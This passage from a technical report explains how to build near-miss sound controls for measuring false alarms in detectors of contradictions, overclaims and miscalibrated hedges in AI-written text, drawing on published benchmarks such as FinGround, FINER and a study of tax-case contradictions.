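The method therefore produces near-miss defects, which, like the near misses in SIN-Verify, measure recall and can't replace sound controls. A sound claim with the same composite structure might not make a good near-miss control either, because a near-miss control needs a feature that makes the detector more likely to flag it. The composite structure seems to make the models more likely to accept a claim, since on average they judged sound composite claims correctly more often than ordinary true ones.

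Since GPT-5-mini wrote the claims, it might have had an advantage in judging them. To test this, Liu and colleagues had Gemini-3.0-Flash rephrase 50 claims in each subject area. GPT-5-mini scored 86% on both versions of the clinical claims. It did better on its own wording for tables (82% against 74%) and worse for charts (66% against 78%). These mixed results count against a consistent advantage, but 50 claims per area are too few to rule out a modest one.

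### Can surface features separate controls from positives?

Even careful editing can leave a surface pattern that separates the controls from their matched positives. To check, a tester trains a simple classifier to tell the two apart using only surface features, such as length, number of digits, word overlap and the presence of particular words. Both members of a pair should be in the training set or both in the test set. If there is no such pattern and the two kinds are equal in number, the classifier's accuracy on new items should be near 50%. On 200 items, accuracy between about 43% and 57% is consistent with guessing.

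The classifier's features must not include the defect itself. A program that compares the two dates in the headcount pairs would separate controls from positives perfectly. This is the correct result, because a contradiction checker has to make the same comparison.

The overclaim pair from the running example would fail this check. The only difference between the control and the positive is the hedge "may have". If the whole family follows this pattern, the word "may" identifies every control, and a detector that passes any sentence with "may" in it gets a perfect score. The tester can break the link by adding two kinds of item:

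- a sound sentence without the word, such as "Sales rose in all twelve shops after the layout changed"
- a defective sentence with it, such as "The new layout, which may stay in place next year, raised sales in all twelve shops"

If the classifier fails, the listed features don't reveal the answer, but others still might. The tester can also change one feature and see whether the detector's answers change. Liu and colleagues did this because their composite claims were longer than ordinary false ones. They rewrote 50 ordinary false claims in each subject area in a longer, more formal style without changing the error. The models rejected the rewritten claims about as often as the originals, so length doesn't explain why the composite claims were harder.

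### Auditing the labels

A surface check can't show whether the controls are sound, so people have to read a random sample and decide whether each item meets the condition from step 1. The tester should mix some positives into the sample, or the readers will soon expect everything to be sound. Readers also need an "ambiguous" option so they don't have to guess.

To check HateCheck's labels, five annotators from a trained group of ten labeled every item. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of items. The items were short, explicit sentences averaging about nine words, and such high agreement is easier to reach on these than on a long AI-written report.

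Liu and colleagues used a lighter procedure, in which one of the researchers reviewed all 685 generated claims and kept 583. Most of the rejected claims were ambiguous, and a smaller number were invalid, typically because the altered claim was still compatible with the source. Liu and colleagues argue that one reviewer is enough for a yes-or-no comparison with a source, though they accept that several would make the labels more reliable. A separate problem is that the reviewer could see which statement the model had corrupted, and so knew the intended answer. A reader who has been shown the supposed error is less likely to notice that the claim is true after all.

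In NEI-CAP, by Qiu and colleagues, two annotators usually agreed on whether an item was valid, but they agreed on the kind of insufficiency only 54.9% of the time. Assigning an item to a family by the rule that produced it is therefore safer than relying on a reader's impression.

### How FINER screened its items

Some sets are too large for people to read in full. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of questions about images, and many of the questions mention something that isn't in the image. For every real object, attribute or relation in an image, a language model proposed four false alternatives. *FINER* calls these "negatives", but they are positives in this report's terms because each is meant to make a description false. An alternative is mislabeled if it happens to be true, as when the model offered "ground" in place of "wall" for an image in which the ground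 was visible.

To find the bad ones, Xiao and colleagues showed another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the image and all five options and had it choose the real one. They also calculated the entropy of its answer,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to option i. H is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and about 1.61 when it spreads it evenly over five. A wrong choice with low entropy suggests that the chosen alternative really is in the image. The model's choice of "ground" had an entropy of 0.0119.

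An annotator then set the entropy cutoff by inspecting the wrong choices ten at a time, starting with the most confident and moving toward higher entropy until a batch contained no bad alternatives. The cutoff was 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the type of item. The language model replaced every alternative below the cutoff, and Qwen checked the replacements in the same way. The two versions of the benchmark needed 9,119 replacements in total.

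This finds suspicious items efficiently, but it doesn't measure how many bad ones remain. A batch of ten with no bad items is weak evidence, because it would occur about 5% of the time even if 26% of such items were bad. Xiao and colleagues also tested the finished set with Qwen, which chose the real option 83% to 94% of the time. This check is partly circular, because they had already replaced the items on which Qwen was confidently wrong. Some of the replaced items were valid, so the screening may also have made the benchmark easier for Qwen and similar models.

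A tester could screen sound controls in the same way, by looking for items that a strong model labels defective with high confidence. Human readers should check those items, because discarding them automatically would remove the controls most likely to cause false alarms.

### How contamination changes the measured rate

Suppose that a share e of the supposed controls actually contains the defect. The detector flags these hidden defects at its recall for them, r, and flags the sound items at its true false-positive rate, f. The tester, who believes that all the items are sound, sees

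Observed flag rate = (1 − e) × f + e × r.

For example, with e = 10.8% (from NEI-CAP), f = 5% and r = 90%, the sound items contribute 0.892 × 0.05 = 4.5 percentage points and the hidden defects contribute 0.108 × 0.90 = 9.7 points. The observed false-alarm rate is then 14.2%, nearly three times the true rate of 5%, and about two thirds of the apparent false alarms flag real defects.

Contamination raises the observed rate most for detectors that are good at finding defects, so it can reverse a ranking. A second detector with f = 8% and r = 40% would have an observed rate of 11.5% on the same set. It would look better than the first, although it raises more false alarms and misses more defects.

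If e and r are known, the tester can solve for the true rate:

f = (observed rate − e × r) / (1 − e).

Correcting the labels is usually better than correcting the measured rate, because the corrected rate is often too imprecise to use. An audit that finds 27 bad labels among 250 items is compatible with contamination of roughly 7% to 15%. With an observed rate of 14.2% and r = 90%, the true false-positive rate could then be anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%. The value of r is also uncertain, because the person who built the set missed the hidden defects, which may therefore be subtler than the matched positives. If r were only 50%, the same observed rate with e = 10.8% would imply a true rate of 9.8%.

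### When the detector is right and the label is wrong

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a detector for errors in mathematical proofs, described in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. A language model checks each proof several times, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller parts. The detector flags the proof if any check finds an error.

As expected, the extra checks produced more flags of both kinds. On a benchmark of 1,000 human-graded proofs, GPT-5-mini's recall rose from about 66% with a single check to 82%. Its false-positive rate rose from 8.3% to 15.0%. (Huang and colleagues treat a correct proof as the positive, so they call these flags false negatives.)

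They then examined some of the flagged proofs that the benchmark listed as correct. They called the model's objection critical if it identified a serious error the graders had missed, minor if it concerned a typo or easily fixed slip, and nonsense if the model had misunderstood the proof.

| Model | Proofs reviewed | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
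| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Of the 50 supposed false positives from the three stronger models, 27 were correct detections of a critical error. If GPT-5-mini's 20 cases were typical, its true false-positive rate would be about 8%, not 15.0%. But the same labels were nearly always right about the flags from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest of the four models. We can't assume that label errors explain a detector's false positives, so someone has to check each detector's flags.

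Almost half of GPT-5's flags concerned minor slips that count as errors under a strict rule but not under a lenient one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is subjective. A precise written condition for what counts as a defect would have settled many of these cases in advance.

### Reviewing disputed items fairly

Huang and colleagues mainly reviewed their detector's apparent false positives. They assumed that verdicts matching the labels were generally right, and that most of the flawed proofs the detector had passed were simple misses. *Eval-Pair Matrix* also describes a review of apparent false positives. Such a review can expose bad labels, but using it to rescore the detector overstates the detector's performance.

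In an invented example, 108 of 1,000 supposed controls contain hidden defects, and there are another 100 known positives. A detector finds half of all defects, so it flags 54 of the hidden defects and 50 of the known positives. If reviewers examine only the flagged controls, they will move the 54 defective ones to the positives, and recall will appear to be 104 of 154, or 68%. The 54 defects the detector missed will stay among the controls. A full review would move all 108 and give the correct recall, 104 of 208, or 50%.

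The remedy is to sample both flagged and passed items from the supposed controls and from the supposed positives. In the earlier example with 90% recall, the detector flags 142 of 1,000 supposed controls and passes 858. Suppose reviewers read all 142 flagged items and find 97 defects, then read a random 100 of the passed items and find one. One defect in 100 suggests about nine among the 858, so the estimated contamination is 106 in 1,000, or 10.6%. For a firm estimate, the reviewers would have to read more of the passed items, because one defect in 100 is compatible with a true defect rate of up to about 5% among them.

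Reviewers should make these decisions without seeing the original label or the detector's verdict. Blind review is hard with a long proof, because even an expert may overlook an error until someone points to it. One solution is to have a separate model write its strongest objection to every sampled item, including those the detector passed, so that reviewers get the same help with each item and the presence of an objection doesn't reveal the verdict.

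The tester should also set the rules for changing labels before the review begins. If an item proves ambiguous, the tester should remove it and its matched partner, regardless of which detector benefits. They should then rescore every detector on the corrected set and report the old scores beside the new ones.

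## Which statements look contradictory but can both be true?

Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true of the same thing, at the same time, in the same sense. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) cites a similar definition from Aristotle, that nothing can both have and lack an attribute at the same time and in the same respect. Statements about different things or times, or that use a word in different senses, can look just as contradictory and still both be true, so each part of the definition suggests a way to build near-miss controls.

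### Do the statements describe the same event?

de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, built an early program for detecting contradictions and argued that two texts can contradict each other only if they describe the same event. In one of their examples, the first sentence mentions a moon of Pluto about 25 miles across, and the second gives the diameter of the moon Titan as 5,100 km. A program that compared only the diameters would report a contradiction.

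Their program therefore discarded pairs that seemed to describe different events. On one development set of 800 sentence pairs, this raised precision from 55.1% to 61.9% and lowered recall from 32.9% to 31.7%. The percentages imply that false alarms fell from 22 to 16 and that the program missed one more contradiction.

Wording alone often can't show whether two statements describe the same event. One pair that got past the filter described five Iraqi soldiers killed by a bomb on a Friday and three killed by gunmen on a Saturday. Such attacks were frequent in Iraq, so these were probably two events. But a sentence that places President Kennedy's assassination in Texas contradicts one that places it in Washington, because he could be killed only once.

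Numbers caused similar errors. The program flagged a pair in which Nike's profit grew by 32% and its US orders by 12%, although the two figures measure different things.

De Marneffe and colleagues also used a looser definition than the one above. They counted two sentences as contradictory if they were extremely unlikely to both be true. Under this rule, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat. They also included conflicting reports by different speakers, such as eyewitnesses who said that a man jumped over a subway turnstile and leaked documents suggesting that he walked in calmly. Including such reports is useful to an analyst who wants to see where sources disagree, but it suits a checker of AI output less well, because an AI report that accurately describes two conflicting accounts has no defect.

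*Beyond Correctness* (2026) sets a stricter rule for grading AI answers. Two conflicting claims count as a contradiction only if they share the same conditions, time and measurement convention, and the answer maintains both. An answer that withdraws the first claim, or presents it only as an alternative, doesn't contradict itself.

### Eight control families

The table gives a near-miss control and a matched positive for each of eight families. The details are invented.

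| Family | Near-miss control (both can be true) | Matched positive (both cannot be true) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The Leeds shop was closed all day on 3 March. It was open at noon on 4 March. | The Leeds shop was closed all day on 3 March. It was open at noon on 3 March. |
| Entity | The Leeds shop first opened in 2009. The York shop first opened in 2014. | The Leeds shop first opened in 2009. The Leeds shop first opened in 2014. |
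| Scope or quantifier | Some shops open on Sundays. Some shops do not open on Sundays. | All shops open on Sundays. Some shops do not open on Sundays. |
| Definition | On 31 December the company had 240 workers without contractors and 275 with contractors. | On 31 December the company had 240 workers without contractors and 275 without contractors. |
| Speaker | The manager says the sale ended on Friday. The cashier says it ended on Saturday. | The sale ended on Friday. It ended on Saturday. |
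| Rule and exception | All shops except Leeds close at 6 p.m. Leeds closes at 8 p.m. | All shops including Leeds close at 6 p.m. Leeds closes at 8 p.m. |
| Correction | The order was for 40 drills. Correction: it was for 50 drills. | The order was for 40 drills. It was for 50 drills. |
| Double negation or restatement | The shop is licensed. It is not unlicensed. | The shop is licensed. It is unlicensed. |

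Some of these families need extra positives that contain words such as "except" and "correction", because a detector could otherwise identify every control by those words. "All shops except York close at 6 p.m. Leeds closes at 8 p.m." is still a contradiction, because the exception covers only York. Likewise, a text can correct the delivery date and still give two different sizes for the same order.

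Before anyone labels pairs of statements from different speakers, the developer needs a written rule on whether the detector should report disagreements between sources. If it should, as de Marneffe and colleagues decided, these pairs become positives instead of near-miss controls. Two figures may also differ only because of rounding or a later restatement of accounts, which is mainly a problem for arithmetic checkers.

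### Apparent contradictions in ordinary text

Pairs of statements that only look contradictory can far outnumber real contradictions. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, searched statements from 117 million web pages for relations that allow only one answer, such as "was born in". Mozart could visit both Salzburg and Vienna, but he could not have been born in both. They then examined 8,844 pairs of statements that gave different answers for the same name and relation, and found that only 110 (1.2%) were real contradictions.

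The other pairs had several causes:

- **Shared names:** one John Smith was born in 1883 and another in 1997.
- **Parts and wholes:** Mozart was born in Salzburg and in Austria.
- **Synonyms:** he died of renal failure and of kidney failure.
- **Different kinds of answer:** a person can be born in a city and in a year.

The program also chose 5 of its 20 relations wrongly, because they allow more than one answer. These errors probably added to the number of sound pairs.

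At the program's best balance of precision and recall, 49% of its false alarms came from shared names, 34% from missing knowledge of parts and wholes, and 14% from missing synonyms. An AI-written report on one company will contain fewer namesakes than the web does, so these shares are a poor guide to how many controls each family needs. They do show why a tester should state in the text how two entities with the same name differ. If both sentences say only "John Smith", people can reasonably disagree about the label.

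A detector may also flag statements about different entities as contradictory because its prompt doesn't define "contradiction". In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), a language model checked WhatsApp's privacy policy. One sentence named WhatsApp Ireland as the provider for users in the European Union, and another gave WhatsApp LLC in the United States as the contact for privacy questions. The model flagged the pair when the prompt didn't define the term, but not when the prompt included precise criteria.

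Business documents also contain statements that look contradictory but can both be true. For *ContraGen*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) generated 84 documents for an invented aerospace company and had a language model insert contradictions. People then labeled pairs of passages, including some that the detectors had flagged by mistake. In one consistent pair, a senior engineer starts the design phase and a different person oversees the engineers in it. The language model GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified this pair as a contradiction.

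The published scores imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 112 (31%) of the 361 pairs of statements from different documents that don't contradict each other. It caught 89% of the real contradictions between documents. The false-positive rate on ordinary business text is probably lower, because Mantravadi and colleagues collected the pairs largely from those the detectors had flagged.

The instructions for inserting contradictions also included a pair of statements that do not contradict each other. The first was that a training policy "applies to all regional offices globally", and the second was that it "applies to the APAC (Asia-Pacific) offices". Both can be true because the APAC offices are among the regional offices. Adding "only" before "to the APAC offices" would have created a contradiction. Human reviewers later checked whether the inserted statements conflicted.

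### Contradictions in tax cases

In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested six language models on contradictions in short descriptions of US tax cases. They started with 91 clean cases from SARA, a collection of tax problems with known answers. They made 108 contradictory versions from 59 of these cases by inserting a sentence that conflicted with a stated fact. The conflict concerned marital status in 49 versions, filing status in 38 and the number of dependents in 21.

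In one case, Alice and Bob are married and file separate tax returns for 2017. The contradictory version also states that they file jointly in 2017.

The researchers first asked the models to calculate the tax and allowed them to return no answer. The four models that were most accurate on clean cases declined to answer at most 14.8% of the contradictory ones. In 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, they returned the answer to the clean version, which doesn't have the added sentence.

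In a separate call, each model received the same material but only had to check the facts. It could choose the label "none" for no problem, "missing" for a missing fact, or "contradiction". The table gives the average of three runs.

| Model | Contradictions flagged | Clean cases wrongly flagged as contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 75.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 0.0% |
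| Kimi K2.5 | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.2% | 4.4% |

Sadowski and Chudziak then combined the two tasks by withholding the tax calculation whenever the same model flagged a contradiction. The combined system declined to answer 70.7% to 83.0% of the contradictory cases, and accuracy on clean cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points.

The low rates of false flags come from controls that were mostly easy. A clean case has no inserted sentence and usually gives each fact once, so it offers few pairs of statements that could seem to conflict. Some clean cases do mention a widow or a completed divorce, which implies two marital statuses at different times, but the results for those cases are not separate from the rest. (Even 0 flags in 91 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.)

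The choice of labels may also have kept the rate down. Across the six models, the label for clean cases was "missing" 80% of the time, "none" 17.5% and "contradiction" 2.5%. The descriptions leave out details a strict reader could ask for, such as a taxpayer's age, so "missing" was often defensible. But each model could give only one label, so it may have chosen "missing" for some cases it would have called contradictory if the only alternative had been "none".

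### The eight discarded items

Sadowski and Chudziak discarded another eight altered cases because the inserted sentence didn't create a real conflict. They describe three kinds:

- "does not file jointly" beside "files separately", which says the same thing twice
- "not married" in a case about a widow or a completed divorce, which already implies it
- "no dependents" where the only child belongs to a different taxpayer

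If the researchers had kept these eight items as positives, a perfect detector would not have flagged them, and its measured recall would have been only 108 out of 116, or 93%.

However, these examples would have started a near-miss set if used as negatives. Each has an added sentence, often with a negation, about a status that the case already covers, but the sentence creates no contradiction. The study didn't test the models on them.

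A follow-up could build such a set from the clean cases. For Alice and Bob, who file separately, the near-miss control would add "Alice and Bob do not file jointly in 2017" and the matched positive would add "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017". If a model flagged these controls much more often than the original clean cases, its low false-flag rate on the clean cases would have depended on their having no added sentence.

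### Conflicts that hold only by default

The models detected far fewer of the conflicts about dependents than of the other two types. The table gives the results for the four models with high accuracy on clean cases.

| Type of conflict | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing status (38 items) | 94.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Marital status (49 items) | 83.0% | 78.9% | 82.3% | 77.6% |
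| Dependents (21 items) | 31.7% | 55.6% | 58.7% | 30.2% |

Many of the cases about dependents pair "has a child" with "no dependents". These statements conflict only if the child is a dependent, which a reader assumes unless something suggests otherwise. US tax law counts a child as a dependent only if the child meets tests of age, residency and support. A parent whose children have grown up can truthfully make both statements.

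Sadowski and Chudziak kept these items because the wording of the inserted sentence directly denies a stated fact. They accept that some of the apparent misses may be correct decisions. The labels cannot show how many, because when the models missed a conflict about dependents, they usually answered "missing", the same answer they gave for most clean cases.

Counting these 21 items as positives lowers recall for the four models to 75–83%, from about 86–89% without them. Leaving them out would also move GPT-5 mini ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the gap between them is small enough to be due to chance. If a tester counted the 21 items as sound instead, Kimi K2.5 would have the highest false-positive rate of the four, at 58.7%.

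It is often best to add a fact that settles whether the two statements contradict each other. A near-miss control could read "Alice's daughter is 40 and supports herself. Alice has no dependents." Its matched positive, which is a real contradiction, could read "Alice's daughter meets every test for a dependent. Alice has no dependents."

If the tester cannot add such a fact, the item should count toward neither recall nor the false-positive rate, since either label would reward or penalize a detector for a guess. A tax adviser who reads "has a child" and "no dependents" would want to ask about the child, so a developer may still want to know how often the detector flags such items. The tester can give them a separate label and report the share flagged without calling the flags right or wrong.

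Some default conflicts count as contradictions under the looser definition of de Marneffe and colleagues. The two boat sales qualify because it is very unlikely that both happened. The statements about Alice don't clearly qualify, because many parents have no dependents.

Two statements that give different numbers for the same thing can also both be true. Sadowski and Chudziak avoided conflicting numbers because a reader may take the second as an update or an approximation. A tester who wants a firm contradiction therefore has to state that both numbers are exact and apply to the same date.

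### Negation as a cue

A negation often accompanies a contradiction, but it can also make a false statement true. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* describes NegHalu, a dataset built on this fact. GPT-4o inserted one "not" into each statement so that true statements became false and false ones became true. The researchers kept the 1,950 of 6,257 edited statements for which three further runs of GPT-4o agreed on the edit and the new label, then read them all themselves and revised the faulty ones.

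NegHalu covers hallucinations in general, not only contradictions, but its true negated statements still work as near-miss controls. The table gives results for 1,200 negated statements from question answering, dialogue and summarization. Half of the statements are sound.

| Model | Defective statements flagged | Sound statements not passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 84.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.3% | 69.0% |
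| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.8% | 93.8% |

The last column is an upper limit on the false-positive rate because it may include replies that were not a clear yes or no. Even so, the models did not distinguish sound statements from defective ones.

The four models' accuracy on these items ranged from 52% to 74% before the edit and from 42% to 51% after it. Guessing would give about 50%. False alarms increased, but the size of the increase is less certain because the published counts for the statements before negation don't match the accuracy figures. Step-by-step reasoning and more examples in the prompt did not consistently help.

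Negation may not be the only reason for these flags. If the question is where a company is based, "It is not based in Leeds" can be true but doesn't answer the question, and a model might flag it for that reason. A tester can separate the two effects by adding sound negated statements that do answer the question, such as "No, the shop does not open on Sundays". The four models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that many developers use as judges.

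### A checker with no false contradictions

Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, found no false contradictions in a small test. An AI system answered questions about an animated film and gave a time in the film for each claim. A vision model then described the frame at that time without seeing the claim. A small model trained for natural language inference compared the description with the claim and labeled the claim supported, contradicted or neutral.

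The checker labeled none of the 19 claims about the film's content as contradictions, and none of the 7 about its beginning or end. Those 7 mostly described the frame correctly, even if it was the wrong frame for the question. Another 14 claims answered questions with a false premise, such as one about the color of a car that never appears. The checker labeled 4 as contradictions and 7 as neutral. Kumar examined the remaining 3 and found them true.

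This counts against the idea that such checkers reject claims indiscriminately, but the test was easy in several ways. The AI system wrote its claims from a vision model's descriptions of the frames, and the same model described the frames again for the check, so the claims and the evidence probably used similar words. If the first frame didn't support a claim, the checker tried neighboring frames and accepted the claim if any of them did. None of the true claims was built as a near miss. Zero errors on 26 claims from one film is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%.

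An earlier version of Kumar's checker failed on natural near misses. It used a general chat model to compare claims with descriptions. With a strict prompt, the model rejected all 40 claims, including one that had "squirrel" where the description had "squirrel character". With a more lenient prompt, it accepted all 40.

Kumar solved this problem by switching to a model trained for natural language inference, but a model of that type did badly on the business documents in *ContraGen*. Judging by the scores Mantravadi and colleagues report, it wrongly flagged about 277 of the 361 sound pairs (77%), compared with 31% for GPT-4o. Part of the gap arises because some pairs were included in the set because the inference model had flagged them. The texts were also harder to compare, since sentences from two business documents can differ in date, department and scope, whereas Kumar's claims and descriptions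 usually concerned the same frame.

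## When should a hedged statement pass, and when should it be flagged?

An overclaim detector should pass a hedged statement if the hedge expresses about as much doubt as the evidence leaves, and flag it if the wording is still too firm. A contradiction checker can often work from two sentences in the same text, but an overclaim detector always needs the evidence too. Without it, the detector can only go by words such as "may" and "roughly", which appear in both sound and faulty statements.

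### Four kinds of hedge

Each kind of hedge has its own test. The examples below use Halden Tools' records and an invented memo in which the company's sales manager writes that the new layout "probably helped".

| Kind | Calibrated example | What makes it calibrated | Miscalibrated example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Revenue from repairs was roughly £1.4 million | The recorded figure, £1.44 million, is close to the stated one | Revenue from repairs was roughly £2 million |
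| Likelihood | The new layout may have raised sales | The evidence makes the claim about as likely as the wording suggests | The new layout almost certainly raised sales |
| Attribution | The sales manager thinks the layout probably helped | The source made this claim, and made it this firmly | The sales manager found that the layout raised sales |
| Admission of not knowing | The records do not show why sales rose | The evidence leaves the question open | The records do not show how many people the company employed |

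The tolerance determines how close an approximation must be, and it matters most for arithmetic checkers. An accurate attribution can be sound even if the source is wrong, because it is only a claim about the source's view.

Labeling a hedged statement requires checking it against the evidence. "The new layout may have raised sales" fits the actual records, because the season could explain the rise just as well. If the company had instead picked six of the twelve shops at random, changed the layout only in those, and seen sales rise sharply in all six and nowhere else, "may have" would be too cautious. If the records showed that sales rose before the layout changed, the sentence would be wrong despite its hedge.

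Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, use "calibrated" in a related sense. They call a model well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This describes many answers together, so it cannot show whether a particular "probably" is justified. Each near-miss control therefore needs its own label, based on the evidence for its claim.

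A word list is even less suitable for labeling. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts hedges by searching for words such as "may", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear", and ignores a match if a negation appears in the three words before it. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a model hedges, but it would miss "roughly" and "the manager suggests", and count a "may" that has nothing to do with the claim.

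### Sets of four

A tester can build four sentences from one piece of evidence. The second set in the table comes from an invented note by a heating engineer: "The boiler is leaking. I suspect a worn seal, but I haven't opened it up yet."

| Item | From the Halden Tools records | From the engineer's note | Overclaim detector should | Vagueness detector should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated hedge | The new layout may have raised sales. | The engineer suspects that a worn seal is causing the leak. | Pass | Pass |
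| No hedge | The new layout raised sales. | A worn seal is causing the leak. | Flag | Pass |
| Hedge too weak | The new layout almost certainly raised sales. | The engineer is almost certain that a worn seal is causing the leak. | Flag | Pass |
| Needless hedge | Sales may have risen in all twelve shops. | The boiler may be leaking. | Pass | Flag |

In each set, the first two sentences are a near-miss control and its matched positive. An overclaim detector could tell them apart by the hedge alone. The third sentence tests for this shortcut because it has a hedge but still claims too much. On the full set, a detector that passes anything with a hedge has a recall of 50%. A detector that flags every hedge also has a recall of 50%, and its false-positive rate is 100%.

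Whether the fourth sentence should be flagged depends on the detector's purpose. The records show that sales rose in all twelve shops, so "may have risen" doesn't overstate anything and an overclaim detector should pass it. A vagueness detector should flag it, because the wording is less certain than the evidence.

Vagueness can be a defect. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) examines how well ChatGPT interprets social situations, partly to help people who find them difficult, including autistic people. The more uncertainty markers an answer contains, the less useful it may be to them for practice. If a developer wants one detector to catch both defects, the fourth sentence becomes a positive, and the calibrated hedge is the only control left in the set.

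### Hedges and false positives in FinGround

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives one of the few published breakdowns of a detector's false positives that includes hedges. FinGround checks AI answers to questions about companies' financial filings. It splits an answer into single claims, looks for evidence in the text and tables, and labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The last two labels count as flags. For calculated figures such as margins, it also retrieves the inputs and redoes the calculation.

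The main detector is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4o's annotations. On a test set of 1,200 answers containing 4,847 claims, it had a precision of 92.7% and a recall of 90.2%. Guo and colleagues report a false-positive figure of 6.1%. Of the false positives, 52% involved hedged language and 31% involved restated figures, where the evidence contains both a company's original number and its later correction.

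The paper doesn't state what the 6.1% is a percentage of, and the other results aren't enough to work it out. Calculated figures had the highest hallucination rate of any type of claim, 28.4%, so the rate across all claims cannot be higher than that. At that limit, 284 of 1,000 claims would be defective. With 90.2% recall, the detector would flag 256 of them, and with 92.7% precision, it would also flag about 20 sound claims.

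| Possible meaning of the figure | Value implied by the other results |
|---|---|
| Share of flags that are false | 7.3% |
| Share of sound claims that the detector flags | At most 2.8% |
| Share of all claims that the detector wrongly flags | At most 2.0% |

None of these is 6.1%. The same figure also appears in a four-week pilot in which 24 financial analysts used FinGround for 1,847 queries. It comes from the analysts' corrections, and their weekly override rate ranged from 5.8% to 6.3%, but it's unclear whether the 6.1% is a share of flags, claims or queries. The basis of the pilot's published false-negative rate, 3.8%, is also unclear, because the analysts reported 27 misses, which is 1.5% of the queries. Guo and colleagues describe the pilot results as qualitative signals from an uncontrolled trial, and the 6.1% shouldn't be compared with false-positive rates from other studies.

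The 52% doesn't show how often the detector flags a sound hedge, either, because that depends on how common hedges are. Suppose that 6.1% really is the share of sound claims flagged. If one sound claim in ten has a hedge, the detector flags 32% of the hedged claims and 3% of the others. If half of them have a hedge, the rates are 6.3% and 5.9%. A control family of sound hedged claims would measure the rate for hedges directly.

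That family should also separate hedges that mark approximation from those that express likelihood. The main text of *FinGround* gives "approximately" and "roughly" as examples of the wording behind the false positives, whereas the error analysis in the appendix lists "may" and "could potentially" in companies' statements about risk. The two kinds need different fixes because a wider numerical tolerance would help only with the approximations.

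Some labels may also be disputable. Three financial experts annotated 200 test answers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and their consensus differed from GPT-4o's labels in 12 cases. Five of these involved hedged statements about risk and four involved restated figures, which are also the two most common categories among the false positives.

The appendix also describes a "near-miss" test, but its 50 claims are positives because they contain wrong figures, all within 5% of the true ones. The 71.4% result is therefore recall. Numerical tolerance thresholds caught 89% of these errors but raised the false-positive rate by 8.3 percentage points.

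### Why detectors learn the cue

Hedging predicts errors, but only weakly. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available language models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers recorded whether each answer was correct and whether the model had hedged without being asked to.

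Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so a crude detector that flagged every hedged answer would have 24.7% recall, an 11.1% false-positive rate and 64.0% precision. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's terms for evidence, the ratio is 24.7 / 11.1, or about 2.2, so a hedge roughly doubles the odds that an answer is wrong.

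A detector trained on answers like these will become slightly more accurate if it treats a hedge as a warning sign. This causes few errors in training, because correct answers with a hedge make up only about 6% of the total. But every item in a set of near-miss controls is a sound statement with a hedge, so treating hedges as a warning sign there can only cause false flags.

Hedges in this study were also a poor sign that a model was guessing. When a question left out its subject, a model that answered had to guess what the subject was. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, the wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, where chance would give 0.5. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain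 than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half.

The result depends partly on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues put "I think" and "might" in the hedged group but placed "likely" and "generally" in a middle group with plain statements, so some "unhedged" answers express doubt. The two raters agreed only moderately on these groups at first, but agreed fully after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers.

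Hedges carry more information when a prompt asks for them. Tao and colleagues told 80 models to express their uncertainty in words as they answered difficult multiple-choice questions, then had another model rate how uncertain each answer sounded. These ratings predicted errors better than the models' numerical scores or the probabilities they assigned to their words. Relying on hedges therefore helps a detector even more when it is trained on such answers.

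The rating model also tended to score answers as highly uncertain when they ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, as small models' answers often did. Many of these answers were wrong, so the ratings looked informative even though the answers had expressed no doubt.

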